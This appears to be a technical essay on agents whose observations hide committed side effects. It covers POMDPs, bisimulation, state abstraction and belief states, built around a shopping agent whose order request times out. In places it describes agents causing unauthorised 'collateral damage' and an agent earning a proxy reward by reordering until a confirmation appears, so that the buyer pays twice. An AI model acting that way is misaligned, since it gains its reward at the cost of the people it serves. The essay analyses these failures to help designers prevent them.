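# When Observationally Identical States Hide Committed Side Effects in Agent Environments

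## What the agent sees and what the world records

A software agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by acting on other systems. It clicks and types on a screen, loads web pages, or calls tools, which are functions that another program provides, such as "create an order". After each action, the agent receives a reply and chooses its next action. The reply rarely shows everything the action changed, and some of those changes last, such as a payment, a message someone has read, or an order a warehouse has started packing.

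Suppose an agent has to order one replacement part for a machine. It puts the part in an online shop's basket, goes to the checkout and presses "Place order", but the page times out before the shop's reply arrives. When the agent reloads the page, the part is still in the basket. In one world, the shop received the request, recorded an order and charged the card 120 pounds, but its reply was lost. The part is still in the basket because this shop empties the basket only when the confirmation page loads, which it never did. In the other world, the request never reached the shop and no order exists. If the agent presses the button again, it buys a second part it doesn't need in the first world, and the one part it needs in the other.

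The *state* is everything in the world that affects what happens next, whether or not the agent sees it. Here it includes the shop's order records, the card balance, the packing queue, the buyer's inbox and the page in the browser. An *observation* is what the agent receives at one step, such as the timeout message or, later, the basket page. An *action* is anything the agent does, such as pressing the button or reloading. The *history* is the full sequence of observations and actions so far.

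The basket page looks the same after the timeout as it did before the agent pressed anything. An agent that keeps its history can tell the two moments apart, because the history contains the press and the timeout. It then knows that an order may exist, but not whether one does, because the history up to this point would be the same either way.

The order, if it exists, is a *committed effect*, meaning one that has become durable or visible to others, so the agent's system can no longer simply withdraw it. The word "committed" comes from databases. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes a transaction as a group of actions that either all take effect or have no effect at all. Until the transaction commits, the system can abort it and nobody else sees its effects. Afterwards, its effects survive failures, and only another transaction can change them. The definition here is a little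 wider than Gray's, because it counts an email that someone has read as committed, regardless of what any database contains.

### The standard model

The usual mathematical model of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it as a tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O).

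| Symbol | Meaning | In the part order |
|---|---|---|
| S | the set of states | order or no order, card balance, page on display, and so on |
| A | the set of actions | press "Place order", reload, open the order list |
| T(s, a, s′) | the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ | how likely a press is to create an order |
| R(s, a) | the expected immediate reward for action a in state s | the value of getting the part, less any money wasted |
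| Ω | the set of possible observations | timeout message, basket page, confirmation page |
| O(s′, a, o) | the probability of observing o after action a has led to s′ | how likely a timeout message is, given what happened at the shop |

Let s₁ be the state in which the order exists but the reply was lost, and s₀ the state in which the request never arrived. Then O(s₁, press, timeout) = O(s₀, press, timeout) = 1, and the reload produces the basket page with probability 1 in both states. These observations do not change the odds between s₁ and s₀, which depend only on T, specifically on how often this shop's connection loses replies compared with requests. But the rewards differ greatly, since R(s₀, press) includes the value of a part the task called for, while R(s₁, press) is a loss of 120 pounds.

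The running example in Kaelbling and colleagues' paper is a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. If the robot chose its action from the latest observation alone, it would do the same thing in every place that looked the same. Similarly, a shopping agent that presses "Place order" whenever it sees a full basket orders again after every timeout. Kaelbling and colleagues note that some randomness helps the robot because it can break the robot out of a loop. Randomness is less suitable for the shopping agent, which could pay twice as a result.

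Their model also does not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since in general every action does some of both. Opening the order list gathers information and changes almost nothing. Pressing the button again might also be informative, if the shop replies that it already has such an order, but it risks a second charge.

*AutoGUIWorld* (2026) applies the same model to agents that operate computers. The state is the computer's full configuration, including its files and the internals of its applications, and the observation is a screenshot. The agent's choice depends on the whole history because single screenshots are "generally non-Markov", meaning that one screenshot does not contain all the information that affects what happens next. The paper's examples of missing information include scroll positions and half-finished edits.

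For the part order, the state has to extend further, because the order is stored on someone else's machine. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, uses a state of this kind. In its travel tasks, the state contains bookings, cancellations and requests made to the booking system. A hidden variable w determines whether a designated operation took effect, and the next state depends on w, the current state and the action. The agent sees only what its tools return, which does not include w.

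### Temporary and persistent state

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025), which presents a search method for web agents, divides the state of a web environment into temporary and persistent state. *Temporary state* includes page elements, scroll position, open tabs, and text typed into a form but not yet submitted. *Persistent state* includes server data, cookies and other browser storage. Other people's inboxes and bank balances are also persistent, because they stay as they are when the agent closes its browser.

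In the example, the picture of the basket is temporary, and the order and the charge are persistent. The basket's contents are also persistent, so they came back after the reload. They are a separate record from the order, and this shop does not synchronize the two.

Desktop programs also have state that the screen doesn't show. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) divides desktop state into what is visible, hidden application state such as the clipboard and unsaved changes, persistent files, the condition of running processes, and the context of the task. A saved and an unsaved document may differ on screen by one character in the title bar. *StateAct* (2026) points out that a displayed spreadsheet total can be a typed number or a formula. The two look identical until someone changes an input, but whether the task succeeded can depend on which it is. Abrich (2026), in *Screenshots Are Not State*,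 also describes writes that no view displays. The amount of hidden state varies by platform, which is partly why Wu and Yang (2026), in *A platform-aware survey of execution, verification, and risk*, argue for treating web, mobile and desktop agents as separate cases.

Persistent state can also be spread across several systems. *FinalityBench* (2026) models a single order as a hidden log of events: order placed, payment authorised, payment submitted for capture, then settlement or failure, and perhaps a later chargeback. Four systems are notified of these events: the payment processor, the company's ledger, its order-management system and the bank. Each has its own delay, so their records can differ for a while even when nothing is broken. If a fault delivers the same settlement notification twice, the processor's status remains "settled" and looks correct, but the ledger records the money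 a second time. An agent that checked only the processor would miss the error. In the case of the replacement part, the shop's order page and the card statement may differ on the same afternoon about whether the order exists.

Whether a change is temporary or persistent does not determine how dangerous it is, because some temporary changes cannot be undone and some persistent ones can. Dihan and colleagues class actions on temporary state as fully reversible, but Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested a case where that fails. They typed text into web forms, closed the tab without saving and tried to get the text back. Reopening the tab restored the text in an ordinary field in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three browsers restored unsaved text in a rich editor, which allows formatting. The test used two short drafts per case and particular browser set-ups,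 so it does not measure how often people lose work this way, but it does show that temporary changes are not always recoverable. A persistent change can be easy to reverse, as when the agent switches a setting on and then off again.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible effects

How far an effect can be undone is therefore a separate matter. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions that change the world into three classes:

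- An action a is *reversible* if some action a⁻¹ exactly undoes it, so that doing a and then a⁻¹ leaves the world as it was. Setting a flag and unsetting it is their example.
- It is *compensable* if it has no exact inverse but a further action leads to an acceptable state, as when someone cancels a ticket for a fee.
- It is *irreversible* if no compensation exists or the cost is prohibitive. Deleting the only copy of some data falls here.

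The replacement part is compensable while the shop still accepts cancellations or returns. A refund gives the 120 pounds back, but the statement then shows a charge and a refund where it would otherwise have shown nothing. Gray makes the same point with accountants, who never alter the books and correct an error by adding a new entry. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) applies this principle when counting duplicate effects in agent tests: "a refunded double charge was still charged".

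Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state must exist, the agent must already have the authority to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. An order at a shop typically fails the second requirement because the shop issues the refund, and it fails the third once a warehouse worker has read the packing list.

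Later events can also spoil an undo that would have worked earlier. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's database tests, an agent created a table, another user added a row to it, and the undo command then deleted the table. The database looked just as it had at the start, but the other user's row was lost. Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024), in *From Interaction to Impact*, found a similar dependence on timing when they asked twelve specialists to refine a classification of what actions on a phone screen can do. Some messaging apps let the sender retract a message only within a couple of minutes, and cancelling an order has different effects before and after shipment. Even a successful reversal can leave confirmation emails behind. Classifying an action therefore requires knowing its circumstances as well as the name on the button.

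Informed people also apply the labels differently. Zhai and colleagues list a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi classify deliberately delivering content to an outsider as irreversible because the recipient can't unread it. Each is right about a different part of the effect, since a correction can repair a wrong delivery date but can't recall a leaked salary. Sufi, with AI assistance, re-rated 148 tools from the pair's own registry on their five-level scale. Only 75 of the new ratings matched the existing labels, and most of the rest were more severe. This is weak evidence about which labels are correct, because one coauthor was approving mostly machine-made suggestions. But it suggests that a tool's reversibility label is a judgement, and that an agent relying on the label also relies on the assumptions behind it.

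The agent's own context, the text it works from, can always be rolled back. Zhai and colleagues separate it from the state of the world for that reason. Deleting the failed checkout from the context, or restarting the agent from an earlier point, leaves any order in place. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) likewise treats payments and sent messages as consequences that the agent does not own and cannot restore along with its memory. In the example, a restart would make matters worse by erasing the press and the timeout, the agent's only evidence that an order might exist.

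### Two meanings of "side effect"

In software, a side effect is anything an operation does beyond computing and returning a value, such as writing to a file or sending a message. The term is not a criticism, and the order for the replacement part is a side effect even though it is the whole purpose of the task.

AI safety research uses "side effect" to mean damage. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe a robot that is rewarded for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way. The reward depends only on the box, so knocking over the vase does not reduce it. They call such damage a negative side effect. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) applies the same phrase to agents that handle people's email and bookings.

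Both meanings now appear in the same papers. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses "side-effecting" for any action that writes to shared state and "collateral damage" for writes the user did not authorise. If the user asks the agent to cancel one meeting in a weekly series, cancelling that meeting is a side effect in the software sense, and cancelling the whole series is collateral damage.

From here on, "side effect" has its software meaning of any lasting change an action makes outside the agent. An "unwanted side effect" is one that the task did not call for. The first order for the part is a side effect, and a second order would be an unwanted one. Both come from the same button and produce the same kind of record, so the agent cannot tell from the action alone which of the two it is about to cause.

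### Three questions about the two worlds

With only the basket page and the history described above, the agent cannot now tell the worlds apart. A different shop might have shown an order number before the connection failed, which would have let the agent distinguish them. A more careful definition of when two states count as the same for an agent must specify how far ahead the agent may look and which actions it may try.

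A later observation might tell the states apart. The shop may have a list of past orders, a confirmation email may arrive, and any charge will eventually appear on the card statement. Each helps only if the agent can access it and it is up to date when the agent looks. An empty order list one second after the timeout might mean that no order exists, or that the shop is still processing the request.

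If the agent cannot find out whether its first order went through, it may guess wrong, and other people bear the consequences. If it orders again and the first order did go through, the buyer is out 240 pounds until somebody arranges a return, and the shop handles an unwanted parcel. If it gives up and the first order did not go through, the machine stays broken, and the people who depend on it may learn this only when the part fails to arrive.

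## When two different states count as the same

The weakest definition of when two states count as the same requires only that the agent currently receive the same observation in both. A stronger one requires the same observations under every sequence of actions the agent could try next. Bisimulation, which is stronger still in most settings, also requires matching rewards and matching probabilities of moving from state to state.

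### The same observation now

States s₁ (order exists) and s₀ (no order) are equivalent under the weakest definition because both show the basket page. This definition does not restrict what happens at the next step.

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The GUI Is Not the State*, built a test from 800 pairs of situations in real Android apps. Within a pair, the screen and the next action are identical, but the action has different results. The hidden difference is the location of a file, the contents of the clipboard, the order of a list or when a timer is due. If the agent pastes into an empty note, for example, the text that appears depends on what it copied earlier, which the note doesn't show. To check that the differences were stable, the researchers took one pair from each of their 25 templates and replayed each side three times. All 150 runs ended as expected.

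Liu and colleagues call this *state aliasing*. It limits any model that predicts the next screen from the current screen and action alone, because such a model must give the same forecast for both states in a pair. If each state has one certain outcome, and the two outcomes are different and equally common, the model's best forecast gives each a probability of one half, for a log loss of one bit per prediction. More training data does not help, because the input lacks the information needed to tell the states apart.

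The histories differ in these pairs, so a complete record of earlier steps would tell the two cases apart. That record would not help with the part order, because s₁ and s₀ have the same history.

### The same observations whatever the agent does

In 1956 Edward Moore studied machines whose inner workings an experimenter cannot see. Such a machine is always in one of a finite number of states. It displays an output that depends on its state, and each input moves it to another state. The experimenter sends a string of inputs, reads the outputs and tries to work out where the machine started. *Inexhaustible uncertainty*, an account of limits on measurement, gives Moore's definition. States q and q′ are *indistinguishable* if every experiment gives the same outcome from both, or in symbols

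E(q, w) = E(q′, w) for every input string w,

where E(q, w) is the sequence of outputs that the machine produces from q on input w.

Moore also proved that in some machines an experimenter can distinguish any two states, yet no experiment reveals which state the machine started in. A four-state machine is enough to show this.

| State | Output | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
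|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | D | C |
| B | 0 | A | C |
| C | 0 | D | D |
| D | 1 | B | B |

Input 0 separates A from B, because A moves to D, which displays 1, while B moves to A, which displays 0. Input 1 separates A from C in the same way. But an experimenter with only one copy of the machine has to choose which input to apply first. Input 0 sends both A and C to D, and input 1 sends both A and B to C. Once two states have led to the same state, no later input can reveal which one the machine started in, so no experiment on a single copy can establish that it started in A.

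A shopping agent can lose evidence in the same way. Suppose the buyer has never used this shop before, and the account page shows only whether the buyer has ever placed an order. If the agent opens that page straight after the timeout, it learns whether the first order went through. If it first presses "Place order" again and the press succeeds, the page shows "yes" either way, so the agent can no longer tell from this page whether the shop holds one order or two.

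Moore's definition also depends on which inputs the experimenter may send. An agent without the password to the buyer's account can run fewer experiments, so it can tell fewer states apart.

Moore considered only "strictly deterministic" machines and left probabilistic ones aside, as Phillips, in *Computability and Probabilistic machines*, quotes from the 1956 paper. Networks lose messages at random, so for agents the definition has to compare probabilities. States s and s′ are then equivalent if

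Pr(o₁, …, oₙ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) = Pr(o₁, …, oₙ | s′, a₁, …, aₙ)

for every length n, every sequence of actions and every sequence of observations. Capping n gives equivalence over a limited stretch of time, such as until the agent's session ends.

### Bisimulation

Bisimulation compares how the states work as well as what they show. Castro, Panangaden and Precup, in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, define it for a Markov decision process (MDP), the version of the model in which the agent sees the whole state. An equivalence relation on states is a bisimulation if any two related states s and t satisfy two conditions for every action:

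- Each possible reward has the same probability in s as in t.
- The probability of moving into each class of related states is the same from s as from t.

Two states are *bisimilar* if some bisimulation relates them. When the agent sees only part of the state, related states must also produce the same observation.

Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, adapted a method for shrinking automata to find such classes. The procedure first groups states that have the same observation and reward, then splits any group whose members have different probabilities of moving into some group, and repeats this until no group needs splitting. Each round in effect extends the comparison one step further ahead. With n states there can be at most n − 1 splits, so the procedure always ends, but n is enormous if the state includes everyone's inbox and bank balance.

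Bisimulation can distinguish states that an agent could not tell apart by any sequence of actions. Suppose a bank approves or blocks a payment at random, with equal probability, and informs the agent at noon. In one state the bank will decide at nine, and in the other at noon. The agent receives the same messages with the same probabilities either way. But the two states are not bisimilar, because at nine the first becomes "approved" or "blocked" while the second is still undecided. Castro and colleagues give a counterexample with this structure.

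They also show that the order of strength changes with what the observer can see. If every state carries a visible label, requiring identical sequences of labels is stricter than bisimulation, because two exact copies of a process count as different when their labels differ. For the agent's beliefs (its probabilities over the possible states), a strong form of bisimulation is equivalent to matching all observation and reward sequences. So bisimulation can make finer distinctions between states of the world, as with the bank, but this strong form distinguishes two beliefs only if future observations and rewards could also tell them apart.

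### Five kinds of state abstraction

A *state abstraction* is a rule φ that assigns each state to an abstract state. It merges s and s′ if φ(s) = φ(s′). Planning over fewer states is faster, so researchers have proposed many such rules. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts them into five types. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same three researchers, restates the types and their main properties. In the table, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the value of an action is the total future reward the agent can expect after taking it.

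| Type | What merged states must share | Is the best plan for the merged model also best in the full one? |
|---|---|---|
| Model-irrelevance | rewards, and the probabilities of moving to each abstract state | yes |
| Qπ-irrelevance | the value of every action under every policy | yes |
| Q*-irrelevance | the value of every action under the best policy | yes |
| a*-irrelevance | the best action and its value | yes |
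| π*-irrelevance | the best action | not always |

The condition in each row is weaker than the one above it, so it allows more states to be merged. Model-irrelevance corresponds to bisimulation. The type also affects whether an agent can learn the best policy from experience. Q-learning, a standard method for estimating action values, finds the best policy with any of the first three types. With a*-irrelevance, the estimates may never settle unless the agent's behavior is held fixed, and with π*-irrelevance, they can settle on a suboptimal policy.

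Walsh and colleagues illustrate the differences with a grid world in which the agent can move, change a color or raise a counter. The agent loses one point each time it raises the counter, whatever the counter's value, and the counter affects nothing else. They apply the last three types in the table, and all three discard the counter. This is correct by these definitions, because no later reward depends on the counter. But the agent made a lasting change by raising it. If the counter stood for the number of parcels on someone's doorstep, the abstraction would still discard it.

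### Merging and splitting the part order

The buyer's reward separates s₁ from s₀ because another press is useful only in s₀. Suppose the developers instead use a simpler reward that they can compute from the screen, giving the agent one point when a confirmation page appears and nothing otherwise.

A state consists of the page on display and the number of orders the shop has recorded. If the agent cannot open the order list, and the number of orders does not affect the probability that a press produces a confirmation page or a timeout, then the relation "same page on display" is a bisimulation. Related states look the same and offer the same chances of a point, and each action leads to each page with the same probability from both. An abstraction that preserves only observations and reward may therefore merge s₁ and s₀, and, by the same argument, states with one order and two orders that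 show the same page.

Suppose the agent now waits overnight. If an order exists, it receives a charge notice the next day with probability 0.3, and otherwise no notice comes.

| Action: wait until tomorrow | Notice arrives | Basket page, no notice |
|---|---|---|
| From s₁ (order exists) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| From s₀ (no order) | 0 | 1 |

The two states now have different probabilities of moving into the class "notice on display", so they fail the second condition for a bisimulation and belong in separate classes. From the moment of the timeout, an abstraction that preserves the probabilities of future observations must distinguish them, even though they still look identical that evening.

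The split doesn't guarantee that the agent will find out whether an order exists. A notice proves that one does, but no notice comes in seven out of ten worlds with an order. If a notice could only have come that morning, the two states become equivalent again afterwards, permanently. Approximate abstractions merge states whose probabilities are close, so with a tolerance of 0.3 or more they would merge s₁ and s₀ from the start.

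The example generalizes. Write each state as a pair (y, x), where x is a hidden effect and y is everything else. Suppose the next y, the observation and the reward all depend on y and the action but never on x. Then "same y" is a bisimulation, and the coarsest abstraction that preserves observations and rewards merges all states that differ only in x. If x influences other things the agent can't see, such as a warehouse's stock count, those things can be moved into x and the argument still holds. The coarsest abstraction therefore keeps a hidden effect only if the effect can later affect the agent's observations or rewards. Designers can always choose a finer abstraction that keeps other hidden effects too.

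If the developers subtract points for a duplicate order, s₁ and s₀ offer different rewards for a press, so they count as different states even without the notice. The agent still sees only the basket page, so it knows that the difference matters but not which state it is in. If the developers neither subtract points nor show the notice, the two states merge, and even a penalty for side effects is the same for both when computed over merged states.

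### Effects visible now, later or only to others

Some hidden effects are *distinguishable by looking now*, meaning that the agent has an action that immediately gives different observations in the two states and leaves the effect unchanged. For the part order, this could be opening an up-to-date order list. *StateAct* applies this idea to the desktop by giving the agent a second channel that reads files, workbooks and page structure directly. The paper treats this channel as effectively invertible for the part of the state that a task touches, meaning that the reply determines that part of the state. The channel helps only where a program can reach the relevant data, and it gives no advantage in judging how something looks.

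An agent can also miss evidence that appears only briefly. *Desktop-Delta Bench* notes that several events may occur between two of an agent's screenshots. If a message such as "Order received" appears and fades in that interval, neither screenshot shows it.

Other effects are *distinguishable only later*, like the order that may produce a charge notice, or the timers in Liu and colleagues' test, where two screens can look identical until one timer goes off. Delay can also weaken the evidence. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) studies how well a final result reveals whether an early step in a long process went wrong. If each stage blurs the difference between good and bad earlier steps, information about a step is multiplied by a factor η < 1 at each stage, so after k stages it is proportional to ηᵏ. In the paper's example of a 50-stage semiconductor line, with η = 0.85 and 10,000 test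 wafers, final tests can assess only about the last 47 stages. That calculation concerns learning from many runs, but an agent with one doubtful order has only one, so a faint difference weeks later may meet the definition of distinguishability and still be useless to the agent.

The remaining effects are *never distinguishable by this agent, though real to others*. Whatever the agent does, these effects don't change the probability of anything it will observe. For example, if the agent sends a message to the wrong address and the recipient reads it without replying, the recipient learns what it contained, but the agent's later observations may be the same as if nobody had read it.

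Whether an effect becomes distinguishable later or never does depends on the agent's access and on how long it runs. If the agent stops running at the end of the evening, the next day's charge notice reaches the buyer but not the agent, so the order is never distinguishable to that agent. It would become distinguishable later if the agent could read the buyer's card statement and had permission to keep running.

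### How merging makes the past matter

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. Merging states can destroy this property. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) gives a five-state example. From state 1, action a leads to state 2a and action b leads to state 2b. Action a then leads from 2a to state 3 with no reward, and from 2b to state 4 with a reward of 1. If an abstraction merges 2a and 2b into a single state 2, the result of taking action a in state 2 depends on the previous action. The probability of reaching state 3 is 1 if the agent arrived by action a, and 0 if it arrived by action b.

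In the part-order example, suppose an abstraction merges every state that shows the basket page, and the order is actually recorded in half of all timeouts. If the agent has pressed the button and seen a timeout, the probability of a charge notice tomorrow is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. If it has only filled the basket, the probability is 0. The abstract state and the action "wait" are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the history.

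A developer who wants a single number for the merged state has to average. Vereecken and colleagues describe the possible abstract models as weighted averages over the merged states, with weights that add up to one. Different weights give different models, all equally permissible. If one basket page in ten in the developer's logs follows a timeout, weighting by those frequencies gives a notice probability of 0.015, which is a tenth of the correct value after a timeout and too high before any press. When the merged states are bisimilar, the weights make no difference, so merging does not harm the agent's predictions. This holds in the version without a notice, even though the shop may still send two parcels.

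### Correct for which reward, and which observations?

One could object that a correct abstraction never merges states whose differences matter, so anyone whose abstraction loses track of an order has applied the theory badly. The results that Walsh and colleagues restate lend this objection some support. For four of the five types of abstraction, the best plan for the merged model is guaranteed to be best in the full model.

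But "best" means best by the reward that the developers chose. If the reward is one point for a confirmation page, an abstraction that merges s₁ and s₀ is correct, and the best plan after a timeout is to keep pressing until a confirmation page appears. The agent earns its point even though the buyer may pay 240 pounds for two parts. The error is in the reward, so the developers could not have found it using any theorem about abstraction.

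The choice of observations matters in the same way. Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026), in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, model an environment as a probabilistic version of Moore's machine. Each state s emits an observation o(s), and each action gives probabilities t(s′ | s, a) for the next state. An abstraction φ preserves this behavior if the abstract machine, with observations ō and transition probabilities t̄, satisfies

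ō(φ(s)) = o(s) and t̄(z | φ(s), a) = Σ t(s′ | s, a),

where the sum runs over all states s′ that φ assigns to the abstract state z. The authors prove that this is exactly Li, Walsh and Littman's model-irrelevance, and that such abstractions merge only bisimilar states. The observation map o is part of the machine from the start, and rewards can enter as part of the observation. If a designer adds the shop's order list to o, states that were correctly merged before must now separate.

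Zhang, Luo and Baltieri's results on safety depend on the same choice. They prove that properties such as safety can carry over between a full system and its abstraction, which lets people reason about the smaller system instead. In their example, a safety property starts from a rule that classifies each observation as safe or unsafe. If a duplicate charge never appears in any observation, no such rule can classify it as unsafe, so a valid proof of safety could fail to cover it.

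Their paper also explains what an abstraction loses when it preserves only values. Two states can have equal value because differences in their immediate rewards and their futures cancel in the total. If a charge subtracts 120 points, a refund adds 120, and later points count as much as earlier ones, "charged and then refunded" has the same value as "never charged". The buyer might still regard them as different, because the charge left them without 120 pounds until the refund.

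The objection therefore holds only if the reward or the observations already cover every effect that matters to anyone. Someone has to know what those effects are before the theory can help preserve them.

### Abstractions learned for language-model agents

Language-model agents usually work from their full history, so at first they merge nothing. As histories grow they become expensive to process and may no longer fit into the model's input, and developers look for ways to shorten them. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, treat this as a problem of state abstraction. They replace the history with a summary m that a short Python program updates at every step:

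mₜ = φ(mₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁).

The program φ combines the previous summary, the new observation and the last action, and the agent then discards the raw text. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, proposes and revises candidate programs and is also the agent that has to work from them.

Task performance determines whether a summary keeps enough information. The search accepts a program if the agent keeps at least 90 percent of its full-history success rate and reads less text than with a simple starting program. Among acceptable programs, it prefers those with shorter summaries. Chittepu and colleagues considered two stricter tests, which would require the agent to choose the same actions with nearly the same probabilities, or its success rate neither to rise nor to fall. They prove that the three tests are nested, so with the same tolerance, any program that passes a stricter test also passes theirs.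 A looser test accepts more programs, so it may allow shorter summaries. It also lets the agent act differently, as long as it succeeds about as often.

The method worked well in two text-based simulations, the household world ALFWorld and the science-experiment world ScienceWorld. On simple pick-and-place tasks, the agent's average input fell from 281 to 82 tokens per step, while its success rate fell from 100 to 96 percent. Across ten task families and three evaluation runs, the success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher than with the full history (95 percent confidence interval −1.8 to +5.3). Some tasks allowed little compression, and in one ScienceWorld family the summary was 5 percent longer than the history it replaced.

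The learned programs keep many lasting effects of the agent's actions, including whether an object is clean, how warm it is and what each container holds. When Chittepu and colleagues hid groups of these fields from the agent, seven of the eight groups mattered, and success fell by up to 36.1 percentage points. This fits the general argument above, because a task to clean a plate and put it away depends on whether the plate is clean, so losing that fact lowers the score. The simulations include no shops whose replies get lost, so the results do not show whether a program would keep the record of an order that may or may not have gone through.

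The acceptance test would allow a program to drop that record. Suppose a shopping agent with its full history succeeds on every training task, and 5 tasks in 100 involve a lost reply. A program that discards the press and the timeout could fail all 5 and still score 95 percent, above the 90 percent threshold. If the score ignores duplicate orders, the program might not fail any. A lost reply may also never occur during the search. Chittepu and colleagues used 12 training tasks for each ALFWorld family. If each task had a 5 percent chance of a lost reply, a set of 12 would include none more than half the time (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54).

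Because the summaries come from readable programs, a developer can check before deployment whether any field records attempted orders. If none does, the developer can add one by hand, or add tasks with lost replies and score duplicate orders as failures, so that the search favors programs that keep the record.

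## What the agent has to remember

An agent that keeps its full history has all the information it could use to choose its next action. Any rule that uses less, such as one based on the latest screen or a summary, is also a rule for the full history that ignores part of it. The best rule for the full history is therefore at least as good as the best rule for anything shorter. This holds in every POMDP, provided the agent can use what it has kept.

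The agent can't choose its next action from the latest screen alone. In the part order, it should press the button when it first sees the basket page, but if the same page appears after a timeout, it should usually check the order list.

### The belief state

Histories grow with every step, so it helps to have something shorter that is just as good. Kaelbling and colleagues use the *belief state* b, which gives the agent's probability b(s) for each state s, given its history. After action a and observation o, the new probability of state s′ is

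b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b),

where the sum runs over all states s. The sum carries the old probabilities forward through the action. The factor O(s′, a, o) then favors states that make the observation likely, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to one.

The formula uses only the old belief, the last action and the last observation. The expected reward and the probabilities of future observations also depend on the past only through the belief, because earlier events have no influence given the current state. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore have the same prospects under every plan, and an agent can treat them as one without loss. Statisticians call the belief a *sufficient statistic* for the history.

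Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look alike. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes west, and a robot that would hit the end of the row stays put. The robot starts with probability one third for each non-goal square. If it moves east and doesn't see the goal, its probabilities for squares 1, 2 and 4 become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second move east with the same result, they are 0.10, 0.164 and 0.736. The robot sees the same thing throughout, but it learns about its position because its belief takes account of its moves.

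The belief's accuracy depends on the agent's model. If the agent underestimates how often a shop loses replies, its belief will be wrong, but the full history still contains the earlier timeouts that could correct the estimate. Boutilier and Poole also note, in *Computing Optimal Policies for Partially Observable Decision Processes using Compact Representations*, that planning with exact beliefs takes a lot of computation. Rodriguez, Parr and Koller describe full belief states as intractable for large problems, though approximate ones can often stay fairly close. Language-model agents mostly carry text instead of probabilities. To work as well as a belief state, that text has to distinguish between any histories that require different actions.

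### The part order in numbers

So far we have considered two states, one where the order exists and one where it doesn't. In a third, the request is still in flight, delayed somewhere between the browser and the shop's records, and will create an order after the agent has stopped waiting. This is a *late commit*. Suppose that after the timeout the agent gives these three states the probabilities in the second column below, and that any request in flight is sure to arrive. The agent then opens a fully up-to-date order list and finds it empty.

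| State | Belief after the timeout | Probability of an empty list | Product | Belief after the empty list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not placed | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.714 |
| Placed | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In flight | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.286 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.7 | 1 |

Opening the list takes almost no time and changes nothing at the shop, so the agent only needs to multiply each belief by the probability of seeing an empty list in that state, then divide by the total, 0.7. The probability that the request is in flight rises from 0.2 to 0.286 because the empty list rules out one of the alternatives.

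Assume that a second press always creates an order. An agent that presses again without looking causes a duplicate if the first order was placed or is in flight, which has probability 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. If it presses after seeing an empty list, the probability of a duplicate is 0.286. An agent that always looks first stops in the 30 percent of timeouts where the list shows the order, so it causes a duplicate after 20 percent of all timeouts. Looking prevents duplicates of orders already placed, but not of requests still in flight. Waiting and looking again might reduce the remaining risk, although Li proves that checking alone cannot guarantee a single order unless the time in flight has a known limit.

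Whether to press again depends on what each mistake costs. Let D be the cost of a duplicate and M the cost of a missed order. After the empty list, pressing again has an expected cost of 0.286D, and stopping has an expected cost of 0.714M. Pressing is better when

0.286D < 0.714M, or D < 2.5M.

In general, if p is the probability that no order exists or is on its way, pressing is better when D/M < p/(1 − p). Before the check p is 0.5, so the agent should press only if a duplicate costs less than a missed order. If the shop doesn't take returns, a duplicate costs 120 pounds, and pressing after the empty list makes sense if going without the part would cost the buyer more than 48 pounds.

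The value of checking the list can be calculated from the same figures. If either mistake costs 100 pounds, an agent that doesn't check loses 50 pounds on average, whether it presses or stops. An agent that checks and presses only if the list is empty loses 20 pounds on average. But if a duplicate costs more than 2.5 times as much as a missed order, the agent should stop even if the list is empty, so checking saves it nothing.

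Kaelbling and colleagues warn against keeping only the most probable state. In the example, that state is "not placed" immediately after the timeout. An agent that remembered only that would see no reason to check, and would press again with even odds of creating a duplicate.

### Summaries merge histories

Unlike the abstractions in the previous section, which merge states of the world, a summary merges histories, so it can erase a distinction the agent has already observed. Suppose the shop's reply arrives this time. It is a confirmation page with an order number in one history and a message that the bank declined the card in another. The agent could summarize both as "Went through the checkout for one part." From then on, it has the same text in both cases. If nine checkouts in ten succeed, the best it can do from that text is assign a probability of 0.9 to the order existing. With the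 full history, it would know for certain whether the order exists.

In this case, the agent can tell the merged histories apart by opening the order list. It can't do this for an effect that leaves no record to check, such as a message sent through a contact form that keeps no copy. A summary can also omit the timeout and read as if the agent had not yet pressed anything: "The part is in the basket. Next step: place the order." That text gives the agent no reason to open the list, even though the list would show whether the order was placed.

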